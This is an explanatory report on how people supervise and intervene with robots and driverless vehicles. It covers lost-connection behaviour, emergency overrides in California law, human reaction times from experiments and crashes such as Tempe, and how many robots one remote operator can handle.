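A robot that loses its link should stop at once if it depends on its steward to avoid people. If a delivery robot can avoid people by itself and uses the link only for advice, it should respond to losing the link halfway across a road by finishing the crossing and then stopping out of the way, because stopping in the road is probably the worst thing it can do. A maker therefore has to decide which hazards the link protects against before choosing what the robot does when the link fails.

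Laws differ on how to handle a lost connection. In Germany, a driverless vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk condition when the radio link fails. California requires a redundant network for monitoring the vehicle and the link, and asks the maker to describe what the vehicle can do if the connection is lost or degraded. The EU's rule is the simplest: a machine must not operate without its supervisory function. This suits a warehouse, where a hundred stopped robots mostly cost money. It would suit a pavement less well, because one network failure could leave every delivery robot in a district obstructing pedestrians.

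When the signal returns, the robot should stay still until someone deliberately restarts it, as after an emergency stop.

### Override by people at the scene

Police officers and firefighters often reach a stalled vehicle before its operator does. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) writes that more California cities are dealing with driverless vehicles that stall, block traffic or interfere with emergency work, and that existing law does not require companies to send anyone to help. Conklin lobbies for the cities, which supported SB 1246.

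California's current rules do not require autonomous vehicles to have a manual override system. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements, but the rule applies only to vehicles that have such a system. Police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilize or move the vehicle, and the maker must train them.

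Ambulance crews are not on the list of people who get access to the override, although the California DMV counts them as first responders. They can still call the company, whose remote staff must be able to immobilize the vehicle or move it as directed. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the remote staff's duties to vehicles in commercial service as well as those in testing. The statute exempts most heavy trucks from the override provision.

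SB 1246 was originally much stronger on this point. In April 2026, it would have required an emergency steering wheel in each commercial driverless vehicle so that responders could steer, brake and move it, according to an analysis by the California State Senate. By July, the bill let the maker choose between an override system in the vehicle and a way to put it in neutral remotely, according to the California State Assembly.

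The final act keeps that choice. If a commercial vehicle lacks manual controls and an override that lets people at the scene readily disable it, remote staff must be able to do one of three things for an emergency official: put the vehicle in neutral so that the official can move it, make it move as directed, or turn it off and keep it stationary. The text joins these abilities with "or", so a company might argue that any one of them is enough. This would be a poor reading, because if remote staff can only turn off a vehicle that is blocking a fire engine, it will stay in the way.

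If the vehicle still cannot be moved, the maker must immediately send a local incident technician or a tow operator. The technician must have the authority and ability to relocate or tow it. These requirements apply from July 2028, and the DMV may not allow a vehicle that fails to meet them to be deployed.

The steering wheel had the big advantage of working without a network. Under the final act, a firefighter facing a vehicle without manual controls depends on a remote employee, who depends on the vehicle's connection. If that connection is down, the firefighter has to wait for the technician or push the vehicle.

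Neutral also helps less on a slope. Two people can usually push a two-tonne car on a flat road, but on a 10% slope gravity pulls it downhill with a force of about 2,000 newtons, equivalent to a weight of 200 kg, and it could roll away from them. Parts of San Francisco are considerably steeper. A vehicle that goes into neutral therefore needs a brake that someone beside it can operate.

Makers reasonably object to a steering wheel because some robotaxis have no driver's seat, and a drunk passenger could reach any wheel left accessible to firefighters. A small control behind a locked panel would avoid most of these problems if it could release the drive and work the brake without a network. It would also be easier to adapt to delivery robots, which nobody steers from inside.

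Responders also need to know what a stopped machine will do next. The DMV requires each maker to publish a plan that tells responders how to approach the vehicle, immobilize it if it has an override, disconnect its electrical power, turn off autonomous mode and confirm that it is off. But a crew at a fire has little time to consult the plan. An earlier draft of the rules required an exterior indicator showing when the vehicle would remain stopped. The DMV dropped the requirement after industry objections, and the SFMTA complained that the change increased hazards for emergency crews. The adopted rule requires only a light inside the cabin that shows whether autonomous mode is on.

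The SFMTA has the better argument here. A firefighter about to kneel in front of a stopped car may not be able to tell whether someone has disabled it or it is waiting for a gap in traffic. Similarly, a humanoid may be standing still because it has finished a task or because somebody pressed its emergency stop.

### Fast access without letting in everyone

An override that anyone can use will attract pranksters and thieves. Someone could stop a delivery robot to steal the food, or stop a robotaxi to trap the passenger. But if the override needs a password, a firefighter may not have it when someone is under a robotaxi's wheels.

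The Machinery Regulation mostly favors security. Remote-controlled machines must respond only to signals from the control units intended for them, each unit must clearly identify the machine it controls, and makers must prevent unauthorized use of controls where necessary. A fire service's universal remote control would therefore work only on robots whose makers had accepted it in advance. If a remote went missing, whoever had it could use it on any robot that accepted it until that robot's maker canceled its access.

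It is probably best to make a robot easy to stop and harder to move. Anyone near the robot should be able to press a physical stop button on it, as in a factory. A prankster could stop one robot this way, but would have to walk up to it, usually in view of its cameras. Moving the robot or releasing its brakes should require a key, a code or a call to the steward, because a wrong movement can injure someone. A remote command that can stop an entire fleet needs the strictest checks, because an intruder could use it to block a city.

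California's "emergency geofencing messages" have this problem on a larger scale. An emergency official can direct a company's vehicles to leave or avoid an area using ordinary communication methods and as little as a street address, and a hoaxer could try to do the same. The law provides for officials to notify the company before they begin sending messages, and for the company to give them the necessary information. That would be a good time to agree on a code or a call-back number, though the law requires neither.

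### When people give conflicting orders

A robot may receive conflicting orders at the same time. At a crash, a police officer might wave a robotaxi forward while a paramedic tells it to stay, and a remote assistant who can't see either of them clearly might approve a detour. An on-site steward could press stop on a humanoid just as a colleague in another city presses start.

California has partly settled whose instructions prevail. During a traffic stop or vehicle inspection, remote drivers and assistants must comply with police commands and must not make the vehicle move unless an officer directs them to. SB 1246 also gives the technician authority to coordinate with emergency officials on the maker's behalf. Neither text establishes which official prevails when officials disagree. At a large incident, the commander can resolve a disagreement between police and firefighters, but on an ordinary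 street the remote assistant may hear from only one of them.

The safest general rule is that a stop from anyone outranks a movement order from anyone else. While a person at the scene has control, the robot should also ignore remote movement orders, so that a remote steward cannot start it while somebody is working on it. Only the person at the scene, or someone who has checked with them, should hand control back. If two people give conflicting movement orders, the robot should normally obey the one who can see the area around it.

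The robot's own collision protection should also take priority over the remote steward's commands, as EU and German law already provide. But responders sometimes have a good reason to bypass it. A robot might treat thick smoke or a fire hose as an obstacle and stay in front of a burning building. A responder beside the robot could move it at walking pace with a control that works only while they hold it down. Giving a remote steward the same power would be much riskier, because someone watching a screen could mistake a person for smoke.

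### When a stop leaves the robot in a worse place

Most remote stop controls halt the robot where it is, which may be a fire lane, a railway crossing or the only doorway out of a crowded restaurant. The EU supervisor's power to move a machine to a safe position is therefore needed as well as the stop. The robot also needs a stored map of places where it should avoid waiting, because a steward looking through its front camera may miss a "no parking" sign behind it.

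But moving a stopped machine can be far worse than leaving it. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

California now requires remote drivers and assistants to be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. That ability would have helped the pedestrian only if someone had understood the situation and acted in the few seconds before the car moved again. A better safeguard is for the vehicle to stay still after any possible contact with a person until somebody has checked underneath. If it stops because of a lost connection or a software fault and has not touched anyone, it should usually try to move out of traffic.

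A stop can also keep a person trapped. If a humanoid halts with its hand closed around someone's wrist, the steward has to open the hand without making the arm swing or the robot fall. A remote steward may not be able to see which way the wrist is bent, and a small mistake could break it. People at the scene need a release they can work by hand, with instructions on the robot. Before lifting a robot off someone, they also need to know whether its motors are off.

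## How long people beside the machine take to intervene

In experiments, volunteers waiting for a robot to misbehave usually stop it within about half a second, while drivers take nearly three seconds on average to resume control from an automated car. Most of these people knew that something was about to happen, whereas a steward in the middle of a quiet shift doesn't, and may have to do much more than press a button.

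### Stopping a robot arm

The limited direct evidence comes mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s, when engineers wanted to know how fast a robot arm could safely move while a technician stood next to it. *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) found only 11 studies of human performance around robots, although accident reports showed that the risk was greatest during programming and maintenance, when people work within the arm's reach.

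Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, asked nine men aged 20 to 60 to watch a robot arm move back and forth and to press a button if it went past its usual stopping point. The men had practiced beforehand, and three of the 20 to 30 movements in each trial were overruns. At 15 cm per second, they took about 0.40 seconds on average to react, and the arm travelled 6 cm too far. Tripling the speed to 45 cm per second less than doubled the overrun, to 10.9 cm, because the men reacted in 0.25 seconds. They were probably quicker because the faster overrun was easier to see.

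People take longer when the robot surprises them. Helander and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment from 1984 in which volunteers pressed a button to raise the arm and it came toward them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, and two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 seconds. At 14 cm per second, the limit that Japan's industrial safety association recommended for teaching a robot, the arm covers about 20 cm in 1.42 seconds. At the international limit of 25 cm per second, which Helander and colleagues call "clearly arbitrary", it covers about 36 cm, more than the 20 to 30 cm that a technician's face might be from the arm.

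Working conditions also affect how soon people stop a robot. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested five students and four industrial workers. The robot arm went farther before they stopped it if they were doing a more demanding task at the same time, if the light was very dim (10 lux), or if the movement began at the edge of their vision. Raising the light above 100 lux made no difference. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 cm per second for work near robots without a dead-man or enabling switch.

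Fukaya's (1993) experiments in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* are probably the most useful for thinking about stewards, because they varied what the person was doing. In the first set, people sat next to a small robot that suddenly started to move. Those who had nothing else to do, kept a hand at the button and waited less than ten seconds responded in 0.39 seconds. With the hand away from the button, the response time rose to 0.72 seconds. People who were reading a book with their hand away from the button and waited two or three minutes took 0.92 seconds.

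Fukaya also compared sight, hearing and touch. People who could only listen for the robot's motor missed 30% of its starts from half a metre away and 50% from 1.5 metres, in a room about as noisy as an office. A steward with their back to a quiet robot in a busy restaurant would presumably do worse. Touch worked better than sight because a moving arm pulls on the hand resting on it, which gets the attention of someone absorbed in other work, but few stewards can keep a hand on the robot for a whole shift.

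A second set of experiments, with a larger robot, compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. The older group was slower on average when given a second task, but three of its members were about as fast as the young people. This is a good reason to test individual stewards instead of setting an age limit. Fukaya adds that even the fast ones may slow down if nothing happens for a long time.

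| Experiment | What the person was doing | Average time to stop | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helander and colleagues, 15 cm per second | Watching for overruns | 0.40 s | Not given |
| Helander and colleagues, 45 cm per second | Watching for overruns | 0.25 s | Not given |
| Japanese experiment of 1984 | Moving the robot with a button | 0.53 s | About 0.45 s |
| Fukaya, young people | Only watching | 0.24 s | 0.08 s |
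| Fukaya, older people | Watching while reading numbers aloud | 0.38 s | 0.09 s |
| Fukaya, small robot | Reading a book, hand away from the button | 0.92 s | 0.08 s |

Moving the hand to a nearby button takes up a small part of these times. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured only the time between letting go of a touch pad and pressing a stop button on the same handset. Twelve men needed 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, depending on the button's position and size. They had each practiced 20 stops, and Collins had told them to expect frequent malfunctions.

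For buttons farther away, Helander and colleagues use Fitts' law, a standard formula for how long people take to reach a target:

movement time = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance to the button, S is its size, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. A hand 30 cm from a 4 cm button needs between 0.21 and 0.36 seconds to reach it. The formula covers only the arm movement. A steward on the other side of the room must first walk to the button, which takes far longer than any time in the table.

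There seem to be few comparable measurements for newer robots. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which professional dancers improvised in contact with two collaborative robot arms. One team member watched each arm, holding a red button to press if there was trouble. Once, the wrong recorded movement played and an arm came surprisingly close to a table, and the person responsible stopped it. The study did not time the stop. The dancers deliberately turned their backs on a moving arm and brushed against it, so the person at the button had to judge whether they were performing or in danger. This problem did not arise in the older experiments. In Helander's, any movement beyond the target was a fault, whereas a steward watching a humanoid hand a plate to a child has no such clear rule for when to intervene.

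Most of the old experiments also used arms that moved at less than half a metre per second. A humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in 0.40 seconds and 1.4 metres in 0.92 seconds, before it begins to stop.

### Resuming control of a car

Researchers have studied drivers much more thoroughly than robot attendants. A driver using automation is in a similar position to an on-site steward, but is already seated with a wheel and brake pedal within reach.

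The largest summary, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from the alert, or from the hazard if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 averages, for different groups and conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car.

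People tend to take longer to intervene when they have more time, so the times partly measure how urgent the situation seemed. Drivers who took a long time may have been able to act faster. In the slowest case, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown and they used about 20 seconds of it. In one of the fastest, they had to brake for an obvious red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

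| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Any alert, instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Sound or vibration, instead of only a visual alert | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

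The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Still, the contrast between a handheld device and a dashboard-mounted screen is striking, and it matters for stewards who supervise a robot with their phone because their intervention time includes putting the phone down.

*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a presentation by two of the researchers behind the summary, points out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the average of 2.72 seconds, and that collisions come from these outliers. The averages and standard deviations rose together, so conditions that slow people down also make their response times vary more.

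Drivers under no time pressure take longer to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people drive in a simulator while monitoring the automation or reading a newspaper. They took control more slowly when reading, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) summarizes the researchers' advice that designers look at the whole range of times, not only the average.

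*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) shows how wide that range can be. It compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 in a Tesla on English motorways. Both groups were told to resume control only when they felt it was safe.

| Setting | Median | Interquartile range | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 26 drivers | 4.56 s | 1.63 s | 25.75 s |
| Motorway, 12 drivers | 3.08 s | 1.16 s | 15.41 s |

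The motorway drivers were faster, but they had taken extra driver training and had a safety driver beside them. They were also asked to switch between manual and automated driving every 30 to 45 seconds, which left little time for their attention to drift. Still, one takeover lasted more than 15 seconds. At 70 miles per hour (31 metres per second), the car travels almost half a kilometre in that time.

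Newer work has mostly confirmed that intervention times vary too much to be given as a single number. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found large differences between drivers and situations. In one experiment they cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The reviewers argue for warning times that adapt to the driver. They also find that giving drivers much more time than they need can worsen the outcome, partly because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

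Some cars on sale give drivers far too little time to take over. In the 2025 road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifted out of their lane when they reached the limits of their automation. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Most drivers could not respond that quickly, though a volunteer with a hand on a stop button might.

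### From first touch to control

Takeover time measures how quickly a driver responds, but not whether the response was right. Under the international definition, it ends when manual driving starts, and Liang and colleagues note that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some end the measurement when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others, including Liang and colleagues, wait for the first conscious input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

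After reacting, a person still has to regain stable control, and the time this takes depends on different factors. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a 2022 simulator study with 30 participants, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react (standard deviation 0.62 seconds). The distance to the car ahead and that car's acceleration or braking had no significant effect on reaction time, but did affect how long drivers then needed to get their own car under control. A steward who reacts equally fast to an easy problem and a hard one may therefore take much longer to solve the hard one.

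Sometimes the person cannot take control in time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who concluded that stable control is almost impossible to regain in some situations, and that the car should then stop by itself without asking the driver to take over. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to automated lane changes. Its design adds up the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and stabilize the car. If the total exceeds the time available, the car gives a stronger warning and immediately starts braking or takes other action to avoid a collision.

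After a robot hits someone, people nearby may also have to free the person, which can take much longer than stopping the machine. Surgical robots are the clearest example of how long freeing a person can take. If a patient's heart stops during an operation, the staff at the table have to make the instruments release any tissue, withdraw them, detach the robot's arms from the tubes that enter the body, and roll the machine away before they have full access to the patient. The surgeon usually sits at a console a few metres away and is not in sterile clothing, so the assistant and nurses do much of this work.

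As a rule of thumb, a practiced team can undock the robot in roughly a minute, more than a hundred times as long as it takes to press a stop button. A team that has to work out the order of the steps will be slower, and may injure the patient by pulling away an arm whose instrument is still closed. Practice probably matters more for undocking than for pressing a stop button, because several people must each know their part.

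The same is probably true of lifting a fallen humanoid off someone. A permit that specifies only how fast the steward must press a button does not cover most of the rescue.

### Why attention fades

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured this in the 1940s, after radar operators on long patrols had missed submarines. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

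Fatigue is one explanation. Another is that people learn, correctly, that there is usually nothing to see. The model that Helander and colleagues set out treats the person at the button as someone who has to decide whether an ambiguous movement is dangerous. Pressing is worthwhile only if the evidence for danger is strong enough, and the required strength is

(1 − p)/p × g

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous and g reflects what is at stake in stopping a safe movement compared with missing a dangerous one. In their experiment, about one movement in eight was dangerous, so the threshold was around 7g. If one movement in 100,000 is dangerous, the threshold is about 100,000g. A perfectly rational steward beside a reliable robot would therefore ignore many odd movements that a laboratory volunteer would stop.

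The possibility of a serious injury makes g very small, which lowers the threshold again, and Helander and colleagues note that people adjust less than the formula implies. But employers also influence g. If a manager complains whenever someone stops the robot unnecessarily, or if restarting it takes ten minutes, the steward will want to be surer before stopping it. Helander and colleagues give pressure to "keep the line moving" as an example.

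Trust has a similar effect. Visual Expert, a consultant's website on human perception, cites research in which drivers took over less well from systems they trusted more. This is a problem for supervision rules, because each improvement in the robot makes the steward's job harder to do well.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was paid to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report.

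The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second) when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any hard braking, so the operator heard no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

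The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent around a third of the trip looking down. She took hold of the steering wheel a fraction of a second before the car hit Herzberg and braked about 0.7 seconds after the impact.

She touched the wheel about 0.2 seconds after the warning, faster than most of the volunteers in the robot experiments, presumably because she had just looked up and seen Herzberg for herself. But she responded several seconds after an attentive driver could have seen the danger. Any rule that measures a steward's response time has to specify when timing starts. If the steward is supposed to watch continuously, timing from the alert would entirely miss a failure to watch.

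The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how Herzberg moved, and its braking system avoided hitting her in 17.

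The company had put a person where an on-site rule would require one, with a brake pedal under her foot, but had switched off an automatic system that would probably have braked in time. This is a strong argument against accepting a steward as a substitute for automatic protection.

### How far laboratory times understate real ones

Volunteers in these experiments are unusually well prepared because they have often practiced, know a fault is coming, and seldom wait long for it. Visual Expert cites a 2021 critique, which says that takeover tests are too short for drivers to become bored, tired or complacent. The longest waits in Fukaya's experiments were two or three minutes, but a steward may wait for months.

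In Fukaya's study, moving the hand away from the button, adding a book and lengthening the wait raised the average time from 0.39 to 0.92 seconds, a factor of 2.4. In the driving studies, holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to an average of 2.72, and not having rehearsed recently might add another second. If these effects added up, which nobody has established, the average would be about 5 seconds.

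Drivers testing automated cars on real roads, however, have taken over faster than most people in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers by drivers for four companies that test such cars, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. Google reported 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers in 2015, according to Eriksson and colleagues.

But test drivers are trained for this task and tend to stay ready to use the controls, since the car is still under test. The companies also measured the times themselves, and an average of successful takeovers leaves out cases like Tempe, where the person did nothing useful. A steward with the same training and readiness might achieve similar times for a short period, but a hotel receptionist who supervises a luggage robot between guests is unlikely to.

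A reasonable approach would be to treat the laboratory average as about the best an on-site steward can do, allow at least twice as long for someone with other work, and assume that a few hazards will get no response. The factor of two is a judgment based on thin data, and it applies to average response times. The slowest responses could take many times longer.

### What helps

Attention monitoring would probably have helped in Tempe. The car had a camera facing the operator, but it only recorded her. Suppose an alarm had sounded after she had looked down for two seconds, and she had then taken one second to look up and another 1.5 seconds to recognize the danger and brake. She would have started braking 1.5 seconds before the impact, about 30 metres from Herzberg. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 29 metres to stop, so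 she would have had just enough room. Even if she had braked slightly later, the impact would have been much less severe.

A camera can check where the steward is looking but not whether they are thinking about the robot. It is also harder to use outside a car, because a steward in a dining room walks around and has good reasons to look away from the robot. Many workers will dislike it too. A simpler measure is to ban phones during continuous supervision, although someone has to enforce the ban.

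Shorter shifts have good experimental support. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they performed about as well in later sessions as in the first. Two stewards would have to take turns, which doubles the labor cost unless each has other useful work to do between turns. A business that cannot afford this should probably not rely on continuous watching.

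**Drills** make people faster, at least for a while. Drivers were one second faster in their second takeover than in their first, but they usually did both on the same day, so the studies don't establish how long the benefit lasts. Drills can also make the steward more likely to expect that something will go wrong. Fukaya mentions that inspection lines deliberately mix in faulty products to keep inspectors alert. Similarly, a robot could occasionally make a harmless but obviously wrong movement, such as raising an empty hand at an odd moment, and log how long the steward took to stop it. The company would have to do this rarely enough that staff don't dismiss real faults as tests.

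**Better alerts** save time when the machine can detect that it is in trouble. Sound and vibration work better than a light or a message on a screen. Continuous information may also help. The thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers who could see how reliable the automation was at each moment responded to a failure 1.1 seconds sooner. It also describes the 1997 crash of Comair flight 3272, in which ice made the aircraft roll to the left while the autopilot steered against the roll without warning the pilots. The autopilot disconnected when the bank passed 45 degrees, and within two seconds the aircraft had rolled to 140 degrees. The two trained pilots at the controls learned of the problem when it was nearly too late to correct. A humanoid struggling to balance under a heavy tray should likewise show the strain early, while the steward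 can still take the tray.

The position of the button matters more than its size. Doubling the button's diameter saved less than 0.02 seconds in Collins's experiment, while keeping a hand on the button instead of away from it saved 0.33 seconds in Fukaya's. A wireless stop control on the steward's wrist or belt would therefore help more than a larger button on the wall.

A regulator can test how well these measures work in a particular restaurant or warehouse. An inspector could stage an unannounced, harmless fault in the robot three hours into an ordinary shift and time how long the steward takes to notice it, stop the robot and reach a dummy lying underneath. Repeating this with every steward on the rota would show the slowest times as well as the average.

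## How long remote operators take, and how many robots one can watch

A reachable steward who takes a call from a robot has usually not seen what led up to it. Someone standing in a restaurant already knows that a child has been running between the tables, but a steward at a screen first has to work this out from the cameras. If the steward also covers dozens of other robots, the call may have to wait while they deal with another call.

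### Joining a scene cold

Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that existing accounts of automated driving do not fit a person who has to build this awareness remotely. Unlike a driver who takes over from the automation in their own car, a remote operator has not been in the vehicle before taking control.

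A remote steward's awareness is hard to measure during real work. Laboratory studies usually interrupt the task to ask questions about the scene. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, consider this suitable for a closed track but not for public roads, where they suggest eye tracking or ratings by an observer. They also recommend checking whether remote drivers know the car's speed and the slope of the road, which a driver in the car can feel.

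In a later experiment, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021) showed ten people eight videos of motorways, country roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, the participants described what was happening and what could happen next. They tended to mix understanding and prediction rather than finish one before starting the other. The experiment studied what people notice but did not time them.

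The most useful timings come from a 2017 experiment by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter, although they designed it with drivers of automated cars in mind. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and give their relative speeds. People placed the cars more accurately the longer they had watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

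A steward does not always need such a complete picture. One glance may be enough to tell whether a traffic light is red, but a steward who has to send a robot across a road needs to know where everything is and how fast it is moving. If picking up the call takes 3 seconds, understanding the layout takes 7 to 12 and choosing an action takes 2, the intervention time is 12 to 17 seconds. In that time, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover 18 to 26 metres, and a truck at 25 metres per second would cover 300 to 425. These figures are rough, but the intervention time is far longer than the half second or so that an alert person beside a robot arm needs to stop it.

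A remote operator's work also continues after the first command. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a remote driver who receives a notification, assesses the situation, drives the vehicle past the difficulty, guides it back to a safe state and prompts it to resume driving by itself. The driver then keeps monitoring until both sides disconnect. A company that reports only how quickly its staff answer a call leaves out the time spent on most of these steps.

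### Delay, extra views and early warning

Network delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven American companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

More cameras help a steward find hazards, but also give them more to look at. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes remote driving stations with a 360-degree view, a wheel, pedals and a headset that plays sounds from outside the vehicle. If a steward spends one second on each of six views, six seconds pass before they decide anything. The robot could save time by starting the call with the view from the camera facing the problem. It could also replay the last few seconds, which would help the steward judge speed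 but also take time.

Early warning is probably the most valuable aid, because it gives the steward time to understand the situation before the robot needs an answer. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyzes one form of it, called look-ahead assistance. When a vehicle predicts trouble, it sends its current state to the support center, where software simulates several versions of the next few moments. Remote staff choose a path for each version, and the vehicle follows the one chosen for the version that matches what happens. This adds work for the staff, because each request creates a batch of tasks, and asking several people about the same scene to catch mistakes creates more.

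*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) sets out a sensible way to test both how quickly operators respond and whether their response is right, since a fast response can still be wrong. Participants supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels and stepped in when they thought it was in difficulty. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with the time of the planned failure. They also recorded where the participant told the robot to go, so that they could simulate whether the instruction would have helped.

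There is no published error rate for stewards in commercial service, but errors do occur. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can reject an instruction to drive into a wall because its sensors detect the wall, but it has less reason to reject an answer to a question it could not settle itself.

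### What the companies disclose

Most of the companies' own figures about their remote staff are too vague to check. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked the seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and none would disclose it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo gave the most detail. In its reply to Markey, it said the average time from a vehicle's request to the delivery of advice was "a matter of seconds", including network delay, but it did not give the slowest times. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles, though some of those vehicles would have been parked or charging.

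These numbers put a limit on how much human help Waymo's cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 705,600 minutes a week, and the company provides more than 400,000 paid trips in that time. The agents can therefore spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average trip, and probably spend much less, because they are not always busy and also do jobs such as checking that a car is clean. That is enough time to answer several short questions per trip, but far too little to secretly drive the cars by remote control.

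Waymo also wrote that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. The cars send requests early, even when they could confidently proceed. Such advance warning should help stewards, but it also means that many requests turn out to be unnecessary.

The other companies mostly described what happens if nobody answers. Aurora (2026) wrote that a truck that gets no reply would carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional tracks how long its staff take to connect and to resolve a request, but did not publish the results. If its staff cannot resolve a problem remotely, the vehicle stays stopped and the company may send someone to it. Only Tesla reported that its staff may drive a vehicle remotely under real conditions, as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour.

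Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work under 8 hours and rest for 10 minutes after every 75 minutes of work. May Mobility's schedule looks safer because attention fades quickly in experiments, although an adviser who answers calls is less likely to lose focus than someone who watches a robot that never fails.

### Fan-out

In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they called "fan-out":

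fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again, including the time to understand what is wrong. If a cleaning robot can run for 58 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one person can help 29 other robots during those 58 minutes, so the fan-out (the number of robots one person can handle) is 30.

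Continuous supervision is so expensive because each robot needs its own steward. If a robot may injure someone the moment its steward looks away, its neglect time is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one, however good the steward's screens are. A company can raise the fan-out by making the robot safe to leave alone or by shortening the time it takes to help, but better software for the steward does only the latter.

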